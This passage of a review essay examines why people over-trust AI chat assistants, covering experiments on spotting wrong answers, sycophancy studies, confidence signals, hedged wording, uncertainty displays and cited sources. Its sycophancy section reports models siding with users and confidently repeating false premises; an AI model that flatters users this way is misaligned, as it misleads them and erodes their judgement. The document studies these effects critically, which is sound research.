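Of the 51 people with the AI tool, 27 received a wrong answer, and all 27 chose the wrong vehicle. The other 24 (47%) received a right answer, and all of them chose the right one. The group thus showed no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Most of those who succeeded had phrased the question differently or split it into smaller ones, so they never saw the error. Nobody who saw it asked again. Participants rated the AI tool as reliable as the search engine.

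The gap between 93% and 47% overstates the effect of the format, because the search engine users didn't face the same mistake. A car website with the wrong figure might have fooled some of them too. GPT-3.5 is also very old, and current models would make fewer errors of this kind. Neither point explains why all 27 people accepted the error, although some people in a larger group might have rejected it.

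In a second experiment, 120 people used a similar tool built on the older GPT-3. One group saw its measurements in plain text. Another saw numbers in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw more probable numbers in green. On the misleading pair, 26% of the plain-text group chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red highlighting and 58% of those who saw both colours. Accuracy on the easy pairs stayed high in every group.

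The colours worked by prompting people to ask a second question. Among people who began by asking for the whole comparison at once, 5 out of 24 with colours followed up when the answer was right, and 15 out of 31 when it was wrong. Of the 19 people with plain text who began that way, only two followed up on either occasion. People with colours therefore directed more of their checking at the errors, which users of the warm and neutral chatbots had failed to do.

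The test was favourable, however, because Spatharioti and colleagues had secretly supplied the model with the correct measurements for everything except the first question about the misleading pair. The red numbers therefore tended to be the wrong ones, and asking again brought the right answer. An error made with high confidence would not have turned red, and an ordinary model might repeat its mistake when asked again.

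### Answers that scroll out of sight

Even a reader who asks several questions may struggle to compare the replies. Reddy (2026), in *The Keyhole Effect*, argues that analysing data through chat is like looking into a large room through a keyhole. Each new message pushes the previous ones up the screen, so the user has to remember earlier findings or scroll back for them. Reddy expresses the problem as

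$$O = \max(0,\; m - v - W),$$

where $O$ is overload, $m$ is the number of items a person needs in order to reason correctly, $v$ is the number visible on the screen, and $W$ is the number they can hold in mind, which Reddy puts at about four. For a task with eight items, a chat that shows one at a time gives $8-1-4=3$. If a sidebar keeps four of them in view, overload falls to zero.

If the formula is right, scrolling should matter little in short conversations. A council member who needs three claims about one street has no overload, because $3-1-4$ is below zero. If she compares three claims for each of two streets, she needs six claims, and the overload is $6-1-4=1$. She might then forget that the injury estimate for the first street came with a warning about limited data.

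Counting a chat as showing only one item is questionable, though, because a single reply can contain a table with all six figures, which would remove the overload by the same formula. Reddy also suggests that the chance of error is about $1-e^{-\lambda O}$, where $\lambda$ sets how quickly errors increase with overload, so there are no errors when $O$ is zero. But choosing between two SUVs requires only four measurements, too few for overload, and more than half of the people with the AI search tool still got the last pair wrong. At best, the formula describes additional errors caused by the limits of memory.

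Reddy predicts that people miss fewer differences when they can see two results side by side, but acknowledges that this has yet to be tested on current chat tools and that the numbers for different interfaces are illustrations. Reddy cites a 2022 experiment by Nguyen, Sidorova and Torres in which chatbots took more mental effort than menus for the same tasks. That experiment compared typing a request with picking one from a list, so it provides little evidence about scrolling. Reddy also discusses a counterexample, a guided statistics assistant called StatZ, which reportedly helped people, especially beginners, work faster and more accurately than they did with established menu-based software. Reddy thinks this is because StatZ offered the relevant options at each step, so users didn't have to remember them.

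### A partner that agrees

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It can appear in a single reply, but in a conversation users reveal more of their opinions, which gives the model more to agree with. The Stanford researchers Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues measured it in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), which *Science* published in March 2026. They presented 11 models with personal situations that people had sought advice about, and compared the models' replies with those of other people.

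People approved of the person's actions in 39% of cases, and the models approved far more often. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, an article in Korean, notes that English-language reports described the models as siding with users "49% more often". Lee reads this as a gap of 49 percentage points, which would put the models at about 88%. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of about 2,000 Reddit posts where most commenters thought the writer was in the wrong.

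The published version reports experiments with 2,405 people on the effects of such agreement. After one conversation with a sycophantic model, participants were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise. In one exploratory measure, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who used the other model. Participants still rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues point out that this gives developers a reason to train for agreement, a problem that also arises whenever training rewards approval.

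Another experiment suggests that ordinary chatbots are already agreeable. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes work by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. One validated their views, another challenged them, and the third was a popular model without special instructions. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more, but they felt they learned more with the challenging one and wrote longer, more developed replies to it. The ordinary model had much the same effects as the validating one. Longer replies are a sign of effort, but Hall and Hart's measures don't show whether these people caught more errors.

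Quarrels and relationships rarely have a right answer, but an assistant's tendency to agree with the user can also distort its answers to factual questions. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) cites earlier evidence that AI systems are more likely to accept misinformation when the question assumes it is true. For example, a council member who asks why traffic never moves to side streets after a speed limit is lowered may get reasons for something that isn't true. Yazan and colleagues cite evidence that people tend not to check results that confirm what they believe, so she would be unlikely to check a reply that repeated her own mistaken assumption.

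These experiments all used conversation and compared agreeable models with less agreeable ones. They are good evidence that agreement increases trust, but they don't show that the chat format makes a model more agreeable. If the model is the main cause of the agreement, changing its instructions may help more than redesigning the interface. Lee reports a Georgia Tech simulation in which telling a model not to simply agree reduced the number of replies endorsing delusions by 73.8%.

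### Failures the user never mentions

Records of real conversations show what people do outside experiments, but not what the chat format causes. For *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used AI models to label about 27,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from May 2023 to July 2025. "Fluency" in the title means a user's skill with AI, not ease of reading. A failure is visible if the conversation shows that the user noticed it, for example by objecting, and invisible if the conversation appears to end well but the answer was inadequate. One type of invisible failure is the "confidence trap", in which the AI states something false with unjustified certainty and the user accepts it.

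Potts and Sudhof based their main figures on about 21,000 of the conversations, after removing two large batches of unusual ones. Among the least skilled users, 24% of conversations contained a failure, and only 12% of those failures were visible. Among the most skilled, 64% of conversations contained a failure, and 59% of those failures were visible. The most skilled users also set much harder tasks, averaging 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale, compared with 1.5 for the least skilled.

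Potts and Sudhof conclude that beginners experience invisible failures more often. This is true as a share of failures, but the difference is smaller as a share of all conversations. About 21% of the least skilled users' conversations contained only invisible failures, compared with 14% of the most skilled users'. Including "mixed" conversations, which show signs of both visible and invisible failures, raises the skilled users' figure to about 26% and leaves the beginners' at about 21%. Skilled users evidently notice many more failures, but their harder tasks produce so many that they still miss plenty.

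Part of the link between skill and visible failures also comes from how the conversations were labelled. The labelling model treated questioning and refining answers as signs of skill, and passive acceptance as a sign of a lack of skill. Failures become visible mostly when a user objects, so the two labels partly measure the same behaviour. Skill still predicted both success and visible failures in a statistical model that controlled for the conversation's length and difficulty, but those controls can't remove the overlap. Transcripts also don't record what users do outside the chat. If someone finds an error by checking elsewhere and then closes the chat, the failure will look invisible.

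### What conversation makes easier

People have good reasons to like chat. Yazan and colleagues review a study with 24 search tasks in which people did as well with Bing Chat as with Bing Search, with less effort and more satisfaction. In another study they review, people checked claims faster with a chatbot's help than with Wikipedia passages and were about as accurate overall, but they did worse when the chatbot's explanation was wrong. The SUV experiment had the same pattern.

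Chat also makes checking easier, because a follow-up question takes only a few seconds. The colour-coded numbers helped because people could ask one. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who consulted another AI source tended to be more accurate, but web searching was not linked to a similar difference. The people who consulted another AI chose to do so, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

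The Delft study's tests found no significant improvement in understanding with the conversational interface over the dashboard, despite the improvement claimed in its abstract. The GPT-4 version did worse on the objective measure. However, people with the scripted chat switched to the AI's right answers more often than people who saw no explanations (60% against 35%), so the chat reduced underreliance even as overreliance rose.

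Some people remain sceptical of AI answers despite the conversational format. In focus groups at Penn State, people said they searched for information with ChatGPT but were sceptical of the results because, unlike Google and Wikipedia, it gave no references. Chat assistants now often cite sources, which may have removed that reason for doubt without making the answers correct.

A conversation can draw attention to what an answer leaves out. In *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, people judged how likely they were to eat at a restaurant, sometimes without seeing its inspection grade. They were more likely to notice that the grade was missing, and reacted more negatively, in a conversation than in a Yelp-style listing. This would help reviewers if AI assistants left gaps where they lacked information, but reviewers can't notice a gap if the model fills it with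 a plausible invented grade.

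## Showing how sure the model is

A reviewer could spot an invented restaurant grade if the interface marked it as a guess. To do that, the interface needs a confidence signal, which measures how likely an answer is to be right, and a way of showing it that changes what the reviewer does. Existing signals miss many of the errors that a model makes consistently. Several tested displays made people check less, or accept more answers overall, without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", have some of the better results so far.

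### Where the signal comes from

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The confidence signal that takes the least computation comes directly from these probabilities. If the model gave "six" a probability of 0.4 when it wrote "about six injuries a year", the interface can shade that word to show 60% uncertainty.

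However, this number measures how likely the model was to choose a word, and the reviewer wants to know whether the claim is true. A model may split its probability between "six" and "half a dozen", which mean the same thing, or give a false figure a high probability because similar figures are common in its training text. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) notes that this probability may not be what users mean by uncertainty.

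A developer can also ask the model for its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. In a variant called P(True), the developer asks the model whether its own answer is true and reads the probability the model assigns to the word "True".

Developers can also ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. Counting identical wordings would exaggerate the disagreement, so semantic entropy, a measure that Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, first groups the answers by meaning. If $p_m$ is the share of answers with meaning $m$, then

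$$H = -\sum_m p_m \ln p_m.$$

Suppose the council member's assistant answers the injury question ten times. Six answers put the injuries avoided at about six a year, three put them at about two, and one says there would be none. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

$$H = 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230 \approx 0.90 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. If all ten answers have the same meaning, the only share is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the entropy is 0.

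Semantic entropy is also zero when all ten answers repeat the same mistake, so a confident error gets the same score as a fact the model reliably gets right. The measure would probably have flagged Step 3.5 Flash's answers about the animal on the ship's bow, because they kept changing.

Confident errors were common in the tests reported in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026). Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course put each question to a model 50 times. Some of the questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. In 77% of the GPQA results for OpenAI's gpt-4.1, at least 80% of the answers agreed. The shared answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement results.

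On GPQA, gpt-4.1's majority answer was right 48% of the time overall. It was right 52% of the time when agreement was high and about 35% when it was lower, so high agreement was weak evidence of a right answer. Agreement was a better signal for the smaller gpt-4.1-mini when it reasoned step by step before answering, with about 72% right at high agreement and 38% otherwise.

Some of the agreement had little to do with the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the order of the options on 48 questions, gpt-4.1 chose the option with the same content on only 56% of them, which suggests that it was partly favouring certain positions in the list. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) gives a simpler example of a model's bias towards one answer. When asked for a random number between 1 and 10, GPT-4o may answer 7 more than 60% of the time.

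These questions were very hard, gpt-4.1 dates from April 2025, and a few of the answers listed as correct may be wrong. Newer models answer more questions correctly, but in a small follow-up with three Claude models, some high-agreement answers were still wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. The mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on only 20% of its high-agreement answers.

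The other signals did no better. On 50 GPQA questions, agreement among repeated answers had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation was 0.21 for the model's stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). With so few questions, the differences between the three could be due to chance. Ding concludes that none of them is reliable enough to use alone when deciding which answers to trust.

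### What calibration does and does not promise

A confidence score is well calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are correct. Researchers often measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They group a model's answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If agreement among a model's answers to the same question were used as the confidence score, gpt-4.1's error on GPQA would be 0.41, because its answers agreed 89% of the time on average but the majority answer was right only 48% of the time.

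A well-calibrated confidence score isn't always useful to a reviewer. Two assistants might each answer 100 questions and get 74 right. The first gives 60 answers 90% confidence, and 54 of them are right. It gives the other 40 answers 50% confidence, and 20 of them are right. The second gives every answer 74% confidence. Both are perfectly calibrated. A reviewer with time for 40 checks can catch 20 of the first assistant's 26 errors by checking the answers with 50% confidence. The second assistant's scores don't help the reviewer choose which answers to check, so 40 checks would catch about ten errors.

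A developer can therefore improve calibration without helping anyone find errors. After enough testing on similar questions, an interface could replace gpt-4.1's misleading 89% agreement with a more accurate figure of about 50%. But most answers would still have nearly the same score as one another, so the reviewer would still have to check every answer that mattered.

### How often models guess

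A model can also express doubt by declining to answer, but training can discourage this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate text, would lead it to produce errors even if the text contained none. A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid errors but be useless. Tests can also discourage models from declining. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, points out that a test with no penalty for wrong answers rewards models for attempting every question.

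The firm's own test, AA-Omniscience, subtracts wrong answers from right ones and has no penalty for declining. It also reports what it calls a hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines as

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

The rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of all those it did not get right. A rate of 50% means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one half the time and otherwise declined or answered only in part. This is easy to misread as meaning that half of all the model's answers are false.

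The current results page lists the lowest rates. The figures for two other leading models come from Artificial Analysis's announcements, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026).

| Model and effort setting | Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% |
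| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | about 57% (calculated from its other scores) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% |

Claude Fable 5.2's results show why the definition matters. The model has the best accuracy on the test, at 79%, and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 67, so it must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Dividing that by the 21% it did not get right gives a rate of roughly 57%, although rounding could move it several points either way. A user who asks it these questions would still see a wrong answer only about once in eight questions.

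A low hallucination rate doesn't mean that a model knows much, either. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, probably because it declines to answer most of the questions. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, but also a hallucination rate of 86%, so it gave wrong answers to about 37% of all the questions. The firm has since removed the easiest questions from the test, so the April figures are not directly comparable with the current ones.

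The test measures what models can recall without searching the web or reading documents (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025), so a chat assistant with search may do better. On recall alone, models differ enough to matter to a reviewer. When Gemini 4 Argon can't recall the correct answer, it nearly always avoids giving a wrong one. GPT-6.2 Astra gives a wrong answer more often than not in such cases, so a reviewer can't assume it recalled the correct answer just because it answered.

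### Hedges in words

When a model does answer, it can include a statement of uncertainty. Kim and colleagues tested this with 404 people, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions chosen to be hard for non-experts. One group had no AI. The others saw a fictional search assistant's answers, which were based on real replies from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and could follow its links or search the web. Half of the assistant's answers were right.

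In one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". A control group saw no hedges. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other.

First-person hedges raised the share of correct decisions from 63.9% in the control group to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges raised it to 67.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the assistant was right half the time, accepting more or fewer of its answers indiscriminately would not have changed accuracy. The gain with first-person hedges therefore means that people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

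The table converts the study's figures for right and wrong answers into acceptance rates. Those figures are estimates from several statistical models in an exploratory analysis, so small differences between groups mean little.

| Answer shown | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group, no hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 |
| First-person group, not hedged | 92.2% | 56.4% | 35.8 |
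| First-person group, hedged | 89.2% | 48.0% | 41.2 |
| Impersonal group, not hedged | 94.8% | 67.2% | 27.6 |
| Impersonal group, hedged | 83.1% | 52.0% | 31.1 |

Hedges placed at random seem to have helped by prompting people to check answers elsewhere. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search on about 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. A search tends to support a right answer and expose a wrong one, so more searching can help people tell right answers from wrong ones even when the hedges are unrelated to accuracy. Random hedges would not help someone who had no way to check.

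People without AI still did best, with 74.2% correct, so the hedges recovered most of the accuracy people lost by having the assistant. About 93% of the people without AI searched the web, compared with 19% of the control group.

Random hedging would do more harm with a more accurate assistant. Within the first-person group, a hedge reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 8.4 points and of right answers by 3.0. If users reacted the same way to an assistant that is right 90% of the time, they would accept 2.7 fewer right answers in every 100 and only 0.8 fewer wrong ones. The impersonal hedge, which reduced acceptance of right answers by 11.7 points, would do more harm than the first-person one. An accurate assistant therefore needs to hedge mostly on its wrong answers, which it can't do with a poor confidence signal.

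People also wanted to use the assistant less when it hedged in the first person. Their intention to use it averaged 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 in the control group. A company that wants people to keep using its product may find this drop hard to accept, even if the hedges improve users' decisions. Microsoft nevertheless includes first-person hedges in its design guidance, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and need testing with users.

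Small changes in wording may greatly affect how much people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers to trivia questions when different phrases introduced them. They relied on 4% of answers after "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". They relied on 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" but 84% after "I'm pretty confident it's", though most people would call those phrases synonyms. The figures are rough, since all of them are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. Still, a developer who expresses a score of 80% in words can't assume that readers will take those words to mean 80%.

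### What readers think the model knows

A model's internal confidence may be informative even when its prose doesn't show it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared the confidence of three language models with that of people who read the models' answers and explanations for multiple-choice or short-answer questions.

They measured two gaps between readers' confidence and the model's own confidence. The calibration gap is the difference in how well each matches the model's accuracy. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well each separates right answers from wrong ones, measured by the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer receives more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

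Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. A council member may therefore find a three-paragraph forecast of injuries more convincing than a single sentence, although the extra paragraphs contain no more data about the street.

Steyvers and colleagues then looked at explanations worded to express different degrees of uncertainty. When they counted only the explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed for all three models. The evidence for a narrower discrimination gap was very strong in two experiments and moderate in the third. Readers can evidently use the model's confidence when the wording conveys it.

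The matching used results already collected, so the analysis shows what a well-matched display could achieve without testing one on people. The study also measured readers' confidence rather than their decisions, so the narrower gaps can't be used to estimate how many wrong answers people would have rejected. If the model is confident in a wrong answer, wording matched to its confidence would make that answer sound certain.

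### One score, several steps or every word

A long answer usually mixes solid claims with doubtful ones, and readers can't tell which are which from a single hedge at the start. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether showing uncertainty in more detail helps. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, four right and four wrong. As in the hedging experiment, people could follow links or search the web before choosing yes or no.

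A quarter of the participants saw no indication of uncertainty. Another quarter saw a red bar for the whole answer, based on a number in the model's written output. A third group saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The rest saw every word shaded according to its token probability, with darker red for less probable words.

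| Uncertainty shown for | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 |
| Each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 |

None of the displays helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The groups differed in how they treated right and wrong answers, but those differences, including the low figure for the whole-answer score, were within the range of chance. Overall accuracy was also similar, from 61.7% with the whole-answer score to 65.7% with no display.

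Shading individual words raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers by about six points, and the overall increase was statistically significant. When only a few words were red, people may have felt reassured about the rest. Some participants found the shading a useful guide to what needed checking, while others called it "visual noise". The search tool that coloured improbable measurements red had better results, but it marked only numbers, and asking a second question was likely to correct them.

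When people saw the diagram of reasoning steps, they clicked on links for about 32% of questions, compared with 56% when they saw no uncertainty information. They searched the web for 25% of questions instead of 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a substitute for outside evidence. The scores came from the same model as the answer, so they were not an independent check on it.

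Although they checked less, people who saw the diagram searched more often when the answer was wrong (34%) than when it was right (16%), a difference that did not appear without a display. They also made about as many correct decisions as people who checked more, perhaps because the diagram spared them some useless searches. Searching did not help everyone on these questions. One participant reported checking carefully on the web and feeling very confident, but got only half of the answers right.

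The study can't isolate the effect of detail, because each display also used a different signal and a different picture. The researchers argue that each level of detail needs its own method in practice. They also left the scores uncorrected, although such scores are often too high. A better signal might have produced better decisions with the same displays.

Two differences may explain why a hedge helped in 2024 but a score for the whole answer did not help in 2026. The hedge replaced the "Yes" or "No" at the start of the answer, where it was hard to miss, while the score appeared as a bar, which is easier to ignore. The later participants were also more sceptical to begin with, so a warning had less to add. Without any display, they accepted about 52% of wrong answers, compared with 67% in the earlier control group. All of them had experience with language models, nearly all had degrees,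 and many said that they already checked AI answers because they had seen them go wrong.

### A list of claims to check

A reviewer who knows that a sentence is doubtful still has to work out what might be wrong with it and how to check it. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that helps with both. It marks doubtful words, sentences and passages in a long answer, as well as pairs of statements that seem inconsistent, and ranks them in a side panel. Selecting one opens a card that explains the possible problem and suggests a check, such as a web search or a follow-up question to the model.

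U-Lens ranks single claims using a statistical model that estimates the probability that a claim is true from signals recorded while the language model wrote it. Each claim's priority is one minus that probability, so the claims least likely to be true come first. Mei and colleagues trained the statistical model on 7,059 claims from 150 answers, after GPT-5.4 had labelled the claims using web searches.

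Eighteen people used U-Lens on one long answer and a simpler interface on another. The simpler one used the same statistical model to label each sentence as having low, medium or high support. Participants had to prepare the answer for a teammate and could check only five claims.

| Outcome | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on claims with no error, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
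| Total time (minutes) | 28.8 | 22.3 |
| Correct judgements on the checked claims | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the final note to the teammate (0 to 5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |

People made far fewer wasted checks, finished sooner and found the work less mentally demanding. Their judgements also improved, but by too little to distinguish from chance in such a small study.

Pointing people to an error is evidently easier than getting them to recognise it. About 97% of the claims that people checked with U-Lens contained an error, but they judged only 72.5% of them correctly. They would have done much better by rejecting every claim they checked. It is reassuring in general that people did not follow the tool blindly, but here, after checking, they dismissed some correct warnings or remained undecided.

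The study also provides little evidence about errors that the tool missed. It counted how many of the claims people checked were wrong, which measures how well the tool directed them to errors. A reviewer also needs to know how many errors remain in the text after checking. The researchers chose answers with a moderate number of errors, so there was usually something to find. In an answer with only one error, the tool would still produce a ranked list, and people would probably spend most of their checks on true claims.

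### When nothing is flagged

People who are suspicious of flagged claims may treat everything else as safe. In the U-Lens study, one participant said there was "no way" they would check a false sentence that the tool had not marked, and another admitted to not reading the unmarked text very carefully. A third instead spent extra time looking for problems outside the marked passages. The researchers did not measure whether the marking made people miss more unmarked errors.

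The hedging experiment measured something close to this effect, and its results don't support the worry that the absence of a hedge reassures people. If it did, the hedging groups should have accepted more of the wrong answers that had no hedge than the control group did. The impersonal group accepted 67.2%, almost the same as the control group's 67.0%. The first-person group accepted 56.4%, so seeing hedges on other answers may have made people more careful in general.

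That experiment was a mild test, though, because half of the answers had a hedge and people saw only eight answers. In everyday use, flags might appear on one answer in 50, and months of correct unflagged answers could teach people to assume that any unflagged answer is correct. The word-shading result points towards that risk, because people accepted more wrong answers when most of the words on the screen had little or no colour. Nobody in these studies used a display for long enough to form such a habit.

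The fewer errors a display flags, the more carefully reviewers must check the unflagged answers. Suppose an interface had flagged every gpt-4.1 answer on GPQA with less than 80% agreement. Out of 100 questions, 52 answers would be wrong, and the interface would flag only 15 of those, leaving 37 that look safe. Assume that a reviewer catches 40% of errors without any flags, or about 21. If flags help them catch 12 of the 15 flagged errors, they must still catch nine of the other 37 to do as well as before. If they stop checking unflagged answers, they will catch 12 errors instead of 21, even though they have good reason to think they are being careful.

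A designer with a poor signal can limit this damage by leaving out the number, since a score of 89% can lead reviewers to trust the signal more than gpt-4.1's record justifies. Another option is to show how often answers with that score were right on similar questions, for instance about half the time. This requires similar questions with known answers, which may not exist for injuries on one particular street.

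The interface should also distinguish checked claims from unchecked ones. If the assistant repeats its injury figure in ten samples, an honest label would state that the model gives this answer consistently but that no one has compared it with the accident records. Leaving the claim unmarked would suggest that it is better supported than consistency alone can show. None of these experiments tested such a label, and people might ignore it, as they seem to have ignored the small warning icon in the ginger and chemotherapy experiment. There is better evidence for putting a first-person hedge on the claims that would do the most harm if wrong, provided that readers can check them.

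## Showing explanations and sources

A hedge on a doubtful claim helps only readers who can check the claim. Chat assistants usually try to help them do this by giving reasons and links. In experiments, reasons mostly made people accept more answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Links to accurate sources worked better, as did evidence shown without the AI's conclusion, because both gave readers something to compare the answer with. These benefits depend on people opening the sources and on the sources being relevant, and designers can't assume either.

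Suppose the assistant tells the council member that the street had 31 injuries in the past five years. It could add a reason, such as the street's two busy junctions and school, which makes the figure more plausible but gives her no way to confirm it. It could add a source, such as a link to the city's accident records. Or, instead of giving a figure, it could show her the records for that street and let her count the injuries herself.

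### When an explanation is worth checking

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. If an AI says that a maze has a way out, a person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, they can check whether it crosses a wall. The same type of explanation can work for one question and fail for another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to verify where Einstein was born, but highlighted praise in a film review isn't enough to verify that the review is positive, because the writer may go on to call the film terrible.

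Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the five where it did, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence score were enough to produce the gain without an explanation. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided what counted as verification after the results were known.

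On Fok and Weld's view, an explanation doesn't have to describe how the AI reached its answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that explanations that misrepresent a model's reasoning can give users unjustified confidence and hide the model's weaknesses. Fok and Weld seem to be right about single decisions, since a person can check a path through a maze without knowing how the AI found it. Sun's concern matters more to someone deciding whether to trust the model with the next question.

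Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) add in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. Suppose the council member would need 20 minutes to find the injury count herself, the assistant is right 80% of the time, and she would give up an hour to avoid repeating a wrong figure in public. If she checks the answer and it is wrong, she still has to find the figure herself.

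| What she does | Expected cost in minutes |
|---|---|
| Accepts the figure | 0.2 × 60 = 12 |
| Finds it herself | 20 |
| Checks it in a long report (15 minutes) | 15 + 0.2 × 20 = 19 |
| Checks it in the right row of the records (2 minutes) | 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 6 |

Without help, she does best to accept the figure, and a link to the long report doesn't change that. A link to the right row does. In general, if solving takes $s$ minutes, checking takes $v$, the AI is right with probability $p$ and an error costs $L$, checking is the best choice when

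$$v < (1-p)(L-s) \quad\text{and}\quad v < ps.$$

Here the limits are 8 and 16 minutes, so a check must take less than 8 minutes. If the assistant were right 98% of the time, the first limit would fall to 48 seconds, and she would accept the figure without checking it, even with a link to the right row. If finding the count herself took only a minute, she would do that and ignore the explanation.

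Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five experiments with 731 people and a simulated AI that usually picked the right one of four exits from a maze. Highlighting the AI's path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), but not in small or medium ones. Written directions ("left, up, right") were harder to follow and worked no better than no explanation. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance. In one version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and the 15 people who saw it never accepted a wrong exit.

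The mazes were an ideal case because the researchers drew every wrong path through a wall. A language model's explanation for a wrong answer may have no visible flaw. Nobody can yet check the answers to some questions, such as how many injuries a lower speed limit will prevent next year.

### Reasons and sources tested separately

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran two studies of chat assistants' prose. In the first, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each. They ended up agreeing with ChatGPT in 33 of the 34 cases where its first answer was right, and in 9 of the 13 where it was wrong.

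Participants then tried the questions again with follow-up prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation. Their confidence rose in 19 of 47 cases, but they changed their answer in only three. Checking sources seemed more useful. Across both attempts, participants reached the right answer 11 times when ChatGPT's was wrong, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources. One participant accepted a calculation about grains of rice on a Go board until a source showed that ChatGPT had the board's size wrong.

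Sixteen people are too few to establish an effect, so the researchers ran a preregistered experiment with 308. Each person answered eight two-choice questions, chosen because fewer than half of pilot participants had answered them correctly. A fictional assistant called Theta was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web.

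| Added to the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

When people saw only the answers, they accepted wrong ones more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions on which the wrong answer tends to sound more plausible. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept either kind. The increase was larger for right answers, but the difference could have been due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

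Sources raised acceptance of right answers by about six points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by ten, and the difference between the two effects was statistically significant. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers.

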